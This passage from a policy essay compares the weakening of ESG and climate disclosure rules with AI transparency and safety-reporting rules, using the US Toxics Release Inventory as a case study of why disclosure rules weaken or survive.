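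*Public pension managers urge SEC against scrapping climate disclosures* (Chemnick, 2026) reports that managers of public pension funds told the SEC the rule would provide valuable information that is not always available otherwise. The European Central Bank, which uses companies' reports to assess climate risks in the financial system, warned in 2025 that exempting so many companies from reporting would leave it with less data. The SEC replies that investors who want more information can ask for it, and that companies hoping to attract them will provide it. That works best for a large fund with staff to make the request, but it does little for a small investor and nothing for the village.

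All of this is still prediction, because companies will publish their first statements under the revised EU standards in 2027 at the earliest, and most in 2028. No company ever reported under the SEC's rule, so there are no reports to compare with earlier ones. The people making the predictions also have a stake in them. Companies have reason to overstate their costs, and professional users of free data have reason to overstate its value.

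There is also little evidence on boilerplate. Opponents of the SEC's rule predicted that it would produce large amounts of immaterial text, and one commissioner who voted against it accused her colleagues of wanting to "spam investors". The SEC now quotes a Supreme Court warning about burying shareholders in "an avalanche of trivial information". In its proposal, the SEC treats this outcome as likely but does not measure it. The concern is reasonable, because a company that fears lawsuits has a motive to disclose everything in vague terms. For AI, Weatherall and colleagues did count the Australian transparency statements that repeated the official standard. A similar count of ESG statements before and after 2027 would show whether shorter standards produce more informative reports.

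### What is alike

In both ESG reporting and AI standards, frameworks multiplied before anyone tried to merge them, and the arguments for merging are nearly identical, including the special concern for small firms.

AI rules rarely use the word "materiality", but phrases such as "where necessary" in the EU's code for general-purpose AI and "a principal basis" in the US inventory policy work the way that word does in ESG standards. The organization that would have to disclose first judges whether it must. The ESG record suggests watching these clauses more closely than the list of items to be disclosed. Between November 2022 and July 2023, the duty to report on climate became conditional, while the EU's list of ESG disclosures stayed almost the same length.

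Governments also postponed requirements before moving to remove them. The EU delayed reporting for companies that it later exempted, and the SEC suspended a rule that it later moved to rescind. Colorado postponed its 2024 AI act and then replaced it. The EU has now postponed its rules for high-risk AI systems to December 2027. Those rules may still take effect, since the EU's sustainability standards do apply to the largest companies and S2 became mandatory in several countries on schedule. But a delay gives opponents time to renew their objections, and a duty is easier to cancel before anyone has begun to perform it, because no one is yet using the reports.

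Retreats can also spread from one government to another. When the SEC adopted its climate rule in 2024, it cited the EU's directive and the ISSB's standards as signs that companies would be collecting similar data anyway. In 2026, the SEC cited the EU's cuts and the ISSB's amendments to support its view that detailed climate rules had been a mistake. A legislature that wants to soften its AI rules could cite the EU's delay in the same way. South Korea's decision shows that not all governments follow, particularly when they have their own reason to want the information.

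### What is different

| | ESG reporting | AI disclosure |
|---|---|---|
| Units | Tonnes, employees, euros | Mostly test scores, which depend on the test and the setup |
| Outside checks | Limited assurance in the EU; an established auditing profession | Few required audits; few qualified evaluators |
| Organized users | Pension funds, asset managers, central banks | Regulators, researchers and some business customers |
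| What a report describes | Usually a completed year | A version of a system that may soon change |
| Companies covered | Thousands | A small group of leading developers, but many thousands of deployers |

ESG reporting's greatest advantage is its common units, though they cover only part of what companies report. Companies convert every greenhouse gas into tonnes of carbon dioxide with the same warming effect, so readers can add and compare emissions. But the European Commission now lets companies choose between two ways of deciding which operations to count, and the choice can change the result. Working conditions and human rights have no single unit, and AI disclosure is more like reporting on these than like carbon accounting. For example, a chatbot's refusal rate means little unless the reader also knows the questions, system prompt and filters used.

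ESG reports are also published alongside audited accounts. In the EU, they are part of the management report that directors approve, and auditors already know the company and its records. An AI developer's safety report is usually a separate document that no established profession checks, although the EU's code provides for independent evaluators.

The investors who use ESG disclosures are organized and have money and lawyers. They helped produce the ISSB, and S&P Global attributes the general trend toward the ISSB's standards to investors' calls for consistency. But their influence was not enough to protect the EU's standards or the SEC's rule. The people who most need AI disclosures, such as rejected job applicants, are scattered, and most never find out that they have something in common. If ESG obligations weakened despite such well-organized users, AI obligations that benefit applicants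 may be at greater risk.

Some AI rules affect far fewer companies than ESG reporting rules do, which weakens the cost argument against them. The SEC's $4.9 billion is the sum of costs across thousands of companies, many of them small. A duty on a dozen developers of very capable models can't produce a total like that, but duties on deployers can, because almost any employer, bank or hospital may be a deployer. The ESG parallel therefore fits the deployer rules in Colorado and the EU much better than it fits California's rules for large developers, and the EU's postponements are consistent with this.

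AI systems also change between reports, so a yearly cycle is a poor model to copy. A chatbot's safety results can be out of date within weeks, whereas the dairy company's emissions figure for 2026 will still be correct for that year when someone reads it in 2028. An AI rule with the same wording and frequency as a good ESG rule would therefore give readers less reliable information. It would also need triggers like those Abraham and Bucknall propose, and ESG standards offer little guidance on these.

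ESG reporting and AI standards are beginning to overlap. The ISSB is considering changes to six of SASB's standards for technology and communications companies because of the rapid spread of AI. According to S&P Global, a July 2026 staff paper recommended further work, citing AI, new rules on data governance, and the industry's need for reliable energy, water and critical minerals. Any changes could give investors better figures on the resources AI companies use, perhaps including some of the energy details dropped from the EU's code.

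## Why disclosure rules weaken, and why some last

The EU cut its ESG requirements and the SEC abandoned its climate rule even though organized investors wanted the information. Research on older disclosure rules and on how organizations behave offers several explanations for such losses. Critics of disclosure also explain them by arguing that many of the lost items were never worth having. More than one explanation can be true, but they predict different patterns.

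| Explanation | What it predicts | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| Political economy: a few disclosers bear the costs, while many people each gain a little | Rules weaken most where recipients are scattered and no discloser gains from openness | Rules with scattered recipients last as well as rules with organized ones |
| Industry influence: companies shape the drafting | Cuts match what companies asked for | Drafters make cuts nobody requested, or add duties that companies opposed |
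| Decoupling: an organization displays a structure it doesn't follow | Authors describe gains more clearly than losses, and promise more than they do | Gains and losses are equally visible, or conduct is better than the promise |
| Structural secrecy: nobody who revises a text sees all its effects | Omissions and errors fall in both directions | Omissions consistently favor the author |
| Noise: early texts ask for too much, and readers ignore most of it | Authors cut costly or unused items, and readers understand the rest better | Authors cut cheap items that people were using |

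### Concentrated costs and scattered benefits

*Full Disclosure* (Fung, Graham and Weil, 2007) examined eighteen disclosure systems, fifteen of them in the United States, and concluded that such systems are more likely to weaken than to improve. Legislators usually create them as compromises after a scandal or disaster. Once public attention fades, the companies that must disclose still have reason to follow every revision, while a shopper who would gain slightly from a better label does not. The political scientist James Q. Wilson had described the same imbalance in regulation generally.

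Fung and colleagues call a disclosure system sustainable if its scope grows, its information becomes more accurate and more people use it. They argue that this depends on whether strong groups represent users and whether some disclosers benefit. Nutrition labels and reports on mortgage lending have both advantages. Campaign finance disclosure has strong user groups but few willing disclosers, so it strengthens after each scandal and then weakens again.

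US labor unions' financial reports have neither advantage. Congress required them in 1959, after hearings on corruption. For decades, a member who wanted to see one had to visit a government reading room or pay for copies by the page. In 1997, the Labor Department answered about 8,000 requests, although the law covered 13 million members. *The Political Economy of Transparency* (Fung, Graham and Weil, 2002) found little improvement in the reports' scope, accuracy or use after forty years. The government demanded more detail in 2003, but with the support of nonunion businesses rather than union members.

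Laws that make the addresses of released sex offenders public are a useful test of the theory because the offenders have almost no political power. As the theory predicts, these laws have expanded. Washington State passed one in 1990 and broadened it repeatedly over the next fifteen years.

Even powerful companies don't always succeed in weakening disclosure rules. US corporate financial reporting rules improved over seven decades, usually after a crisis, because pension funds and other large investors kept demanding better information. Companies can also disagree about how much to disclose. In 2002, Coca-Cola announced it would count executives' stock options as an expense. This reduced its reported profit but reassured investors, and it gave the company a reason to want its competitors to do the same.

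The theory fits Colorado's removal of public website statements, whose likely readers were not organized. It fits the EU's restored registration duty less obviously. The people who benefit from that duty are just as scattered, but the data protection authorities represented them. The ESG cuts count partly against the theory, since organized investors could not prevent them. The theory also explains little about AI companies' own safety frameworks, which a company can weaken without lobbying anyone.

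### Industry influence on drafting

In well-documented cases, companies have narrowed disclosure rules. When the US Congress made nutrition labels mandatory, it exempted restaurants and fast-food outlets under industry pressure. After lobbying by groups including the American Beef Cattlemen's Association, it also left labels voluntary for fresh meat, a major source of the fats the labels were meant to help people avoid. A 1994 law then gave dietary supplements looser rules as their sales were growing rapidly.

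Opponents can also stop a rule before it is adopted. In 1999, the Institute of Medicine, an advisory body, estimated that hospital errors killed between 44,000 and 98,000 Americans a year, and called for public reports on serious errors. Members of Congress introduced at least seven bills, but within months the American Medical Association and the American Hospital Association opposed disclosure by individual hospitals. They feared lawsuits and embarrassment, and they reasonably doubted that the figures could account for some hospitals having sicker patients. No federal reporting system followed.

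The EU's code for general-purpose AI lost some duties after companies objected, but that doesn't show whether its drafters gave in to pressure or were persuaded. The drafters also strengthened some rules on outside evaluation that companies had opposed. A better test would be to list every request from companies, campaigners and researchers, and compare how many the drafters accepted from each group.

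Companies sometimes support disclosure rules. Food manufacturers eventually backed a national nutrition label because they preferred it to conflicting state rules, and some may have expected it to help them compete. The US Chamber of Commerce had a similar motive when it asked Colorado to align its AI rules with other regimes.

### What quiet weakening suggests

The idea of decoupling comes from sociologists John Meyer and Brian Rowan, who argued that organizations often adopt the formal structures outsiders expect, such as policies and committees, while their actual work goes on separately. The idea of structural secrecy comes from Diane Vaughan's study of NASA's decision to launch the space shuttle *Challenger*. She found that specialization kept every part of the organization from seeing how far the whole had departed from its own standards.

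Zhu uses both ideas to interpret the companies' accounts of their revised frameworks. If the problem is only that nobody sees the whole revision, changelogs would omit strengthenings about as often as weakenings. An organization concerned with its image would describe strengthenings more openly than weakenings. Zhu found that readers could identify strengthenings from these accounts more often than weakenings, which favors decoupling.

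This doesn't prove intent. As Zhu points out, the people who write changelogs may just be enthusiastic about the new parts. A team that has spent months designing a new kind of risk report will want to explain it, and may see the promises it replaced as details. Weakened commitments may also be harder to describe, because a changed verb is harder to point to than a new section. Asking the drafters privately which commitments became weaker could help distinguish these explanations. If they listed changes missing from the public account, they knew about them and left them out.

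Meyer and Rowan's theory also concerns the gap between what an organization displays and what it does, and comparing two texts can't measure that gap. OpenAI continued to give outside testers access after weakening its promise to do so, so it did more than its new text promised. Structural secrecy better explains some other errors, such as the Australian crosswalk's references to missing sections and the EU law's reference to a deleted field, because these gave their drafters no advantage.

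### The case for less disclosure

A promise that nobody intends to keep misleads readers, so removing it can make a document more honest. If early AI frameworks promised too much, companies would likely drop the promises that are hard to keep. Anthropic's dropped promise to pause fits this pattern, but companies and legislators have also dropped items that are easy to keep.

Long disclosures may also go unread. Shen, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *The Limits of AI Data Transparency Policy*, give the example of US home loans, where fifty disclosure forms overwhelm borrowers. Nutrition labels are much shorter, but Fung and colleagues report that most consumers didn't understand "percent daily value". About a third of shoppers in 1995 and 1996 had recently stopped buying a product because of its label, roughly the same share as before labels became mandatory. Congress and the regulator had rejected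 color codes and other simple warnings. These might have helped shoppers more than a table of figures, though the surveys can't show that.

Shen and colleagues identify three fallacies in laws on AI training data. One of their main examples is California's AB 2013, which requires developers of generative AI to post a summary of their datasets.

- The specification gap: the law asks for information that can't achieve its purpose. A novelist who wants to know whether a company trained a model on her book needs a way to search the data. AB 2013 gives her only a statement about whether the datasets include copyrighted material.
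- The enforcement gap: nobody makes sure that the information is there and correct. AB 2013 assigns no agency to enforce it. US food labels have a similar problem. In 1994, random samples showed that 48 percent of products misstated their vitamin A and C content, but regulators later gave up this kind of checking.
- The impact gap: accurate information changes nothing. If every capable model learned from text copied from across the web, a customer who objects has no alternative to choose.

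Companies may also respond to a disclosure rule in ways that defeat its purpose. When sesame became a labeled allergen, more products listed it, because a company risks less by listing it unnecessarily than by leaving it out. An AI developer has a different incentive under AB 2013, because a full account of its data could help copyright owners sue it, while the penalty for breaking the rule is at most $2,500 per violation.

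These gaps are good reasons to redesign disclosure rules, but generally not to shorten them. Closing the specification gap for the novelist would take more access. Shen and colleagues recommend that each rule have a clear purpose and a standard format. They also want rules to support intermediaries, such as journalists, academics and nonprofits, who can turn technical information into something consumers can use. A document should therefore not be cut just because most people never read it.

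Showing that a cut removed only noise would require evidence of three things. First, nobody, including intermediaries, was using the item, even though it was easy to find. The small number of requests for union reports does not show this, because the reports were so hard to get. Second, readers of the shorter version can answer practical questions at least as well as readers of the longer one. Third, the loss is small for each group of users, not just in total. Australia's National AI Centre consulted businesses before it shortened its guidance, and their answers are good evidence that the old text was hard to apply, but much weaker evidence of what customers would lose.

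### How the Toxics Release Inventory lost and regained its data

The US Toxics Release Inventory shows why the size of a loss in disclosure depends on how people measure it. In 1984, a gas leak at a Union Carbide pesticide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. A month later, Americans learned that the same chemical had leaked at least 28 times from a similar plant in West Virginia. In 1986, Congress passed a law requiring many industrial facilities to report their releases of toxic chemicals every year. The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) publishes the reports in the inventory, which anyone can search by zip code. In 2005, more than 23,000 facilities filed nearly 90,000 forms.

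The full form gives the quantity of a chemical that a facility released into the air, water and land, and how it handled the rest of its waste. From 1995, a facility could instead file a two-page certificate without quantities if its releases and other waste totaled 500 pounds or less. In December 2006, EPA raised this limit to 5,000 pounds, of which up to 2,000 could be releases. It also allowed the certificate in some cases for lead, mercury and similar chemicals that build up in the body, as long as the facility released none.

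For each short form, the database shows the midpoint of the permitted range. Under the new rule, someone looking up a nearby plant could therefore have seen 1,000 pounds whether the plant had released 20 pounds or 1,900.

OMB, the White House office that also sets the rules for federal AI inventories, pushed for the change to reduce paperwork, especially for small businesses. GAO's *Toxic Chemical Releases* (2007) reports that EPA's working group had rejected the higher limit because of its effect on the inventory, but senior managers brought it back. EPA had promised OMB savings by the end of 2006, which left no time for a full economic analysis. The agency held a final review for the offices that relied on the data, but the documents it gave them didn't include the higher limit. OMB disputed parts of this account. The offices' ignorance resembles structural secrecy, except that the working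 group had seen the problem and managers went ahead anyway.

Outsiders noticed in time because EPA had to publish its proposal and invite comments. More than 100,000 people commented, and only about 30 supported the change. The critics included the attorneys general of twelve states and EPA's Science Advisory Board. EPA dropped a related plan to collect reports only every other year and lowered the proposed limit on releases from 5,000 pounds to 2,000, but it adopted the rest.

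Many organizations had practical uses for the data. The Internal Revenue Service used it to find companies that owed tax on chemicals that damage the ozone layer. EPA used it to model health risks, and investment firms used it to choose socially responsible companies. When GAO surveyed every state, 38 said they used their reports to answer questions from the public. Some states also based fees on the forms, so the change could have reduced their income.

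EPA argued that the loss was minor because the detailed reports at stake covered less than 1 percent of the pounds released. GAO counted reports and facilities instead, and found that more than 22,000 of nearly 79,000 detailed reports could disappear and that about 3,500 facilities might no longer report any quantities. EPA's own analysis, reprinted in the Federal Register (2009), showed that 557 zip codes could lose all their detailed reports. In testimony to Congress, GAO added that many of the facilities were in minority and low-income communities. Both ways of counting were accurate, but the national total doesn't show whether a plant with small releases may be the only one in its town.

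EPA estimated the savings at only about $6 million a year, or 3 percent of the time companies spent on reporting, and GAO thought even this was too high. EPA's free reporting software had already cut reporting time by an estimated 15 percent without removing any information.

GAO recommended that EPA reassess the costs and benefits of the 2006 rule. When EPA refused, GAO advised Congress to consider reversing it. Frank Lautenberg, one of the three senators who had requested GAO's study, wrote the provision reversing the rule, according to Crowell & Moring's *Congress Tightens Toxics Release Inventory Reporting for 2008 Chemical Data*. He placed it in a large spending act, which became law on March 11, 2009. The provision nullified the 2006 rule ("shall have no force or effect") and restored the earlier text. EPA restored the old limits in April, in time for the reports due that July.

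The reversal applied only to data from 2008 onward, so the detailed figures for 2006 and 2007 stayed missing wherever companies had used the new short form. The act allows EPA to change the limits again. Congress acted seven weeks after a new president took office, so the objections and GAO's figures might not have been enough by themselves. EPA estimated that restoring the reports would cost $7.4 million a year, or $538 per form.

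### What helps a rule last

The inventory had identifiable users, such as tax officials and state emergency planners, who could explain exactly what the new rule would take away, and GAO could collect their answers. Union reports had a legal basis and a standard form but few users, and they stagnated. For AI, this suggests that a register is safer if named bodies, such as equality authorities or procurement offices, rely on it for their work.

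The data were also comparable. Because each report gave pounds of a named chemical at a named address, GAO could calculate how much information each community might lose. The US inventories of government AI come closest to this. Nobody could make the same calculation for AI safety reports that describe different tests in free text.

A legal basis mattered because it meant Congress could restore the requirement. EPA also had to propose the change publicly before making it. If an AI company deletes a promise from its own framework, outsiders can complain but can't restore it.

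Finally, the revision left a visible record. The old and new limits and the comments were public, and EPA's *TRI Burden Reduction Rule* page still shows the change and its reversal. The EU's cuts to its AI registration form were harder to trace.

A rule that meets all these conditions still may not survive. The EU's sustainability standards had organized users, a legal basis, some common units and an unusually thorough record of changes, but legislators still cut them. The main difference may be that people had used the toxics data for almost two decades, while most companies had not yet published their first statements under the EU standards. If so, an AI register that opens soon with a few useful fields may last better than a fuller one that opens years later.

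### Safeguards and their weaknesses

A visible record is the easiest of these conditions to create, because it depends mostly on the drafters. They could publish a redline, which marks every edit, with each revision. But a redline marks a spelling correction the same way as a removed duty, and in a complete rewrite it marks nearly every line. Zhu warns that a company could technically comply by marking every edit without flagging the important ones. Redlines therefore work best for small revisions, or alongside a list of the important changes.

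For mergers, a clause-level crosswalk is more useful. Australia's crosswalk would have been more informative if it had shown the old and new wording side by side, with columns for the recipient and for how binding each clause was. But someone has to decide which new clause succeeds an old one, and too loose a match can make a removed duty look as if it has survived. An editor outside the drafting team could check the matches once the clause numbers are final, though this would delay publication.

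Drafters could also give a reason for each deletion. Most would probably use stock phrases such as "streamlining", and even a specific, accurate reason can mislead, as EPA's figure of less than 1 percent did. A useful explanation would identify who had used the information, where they could now get it and what they would lose. This is a lot of work for volunteers on a standards committee, so it may be practical only for disclosure clauses.

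Regular reviews let people restore something that a revision removed by mistake, but they also let companies with permanent lobbyists ask for cuts, while scattered users may not know that a review is happening. The outcome also depends on what happens if nobody acts. Colorado's requirement for annual enforcement reports will expire in 2030 unless legislators renew it, even if the reports prove useful. If a duty instead continues until reviewers publish a case for ending it, users don't have to win the same argument every few years. Useless fields could then accumulate, though reviewers could limit this by checking how often people consult each one.
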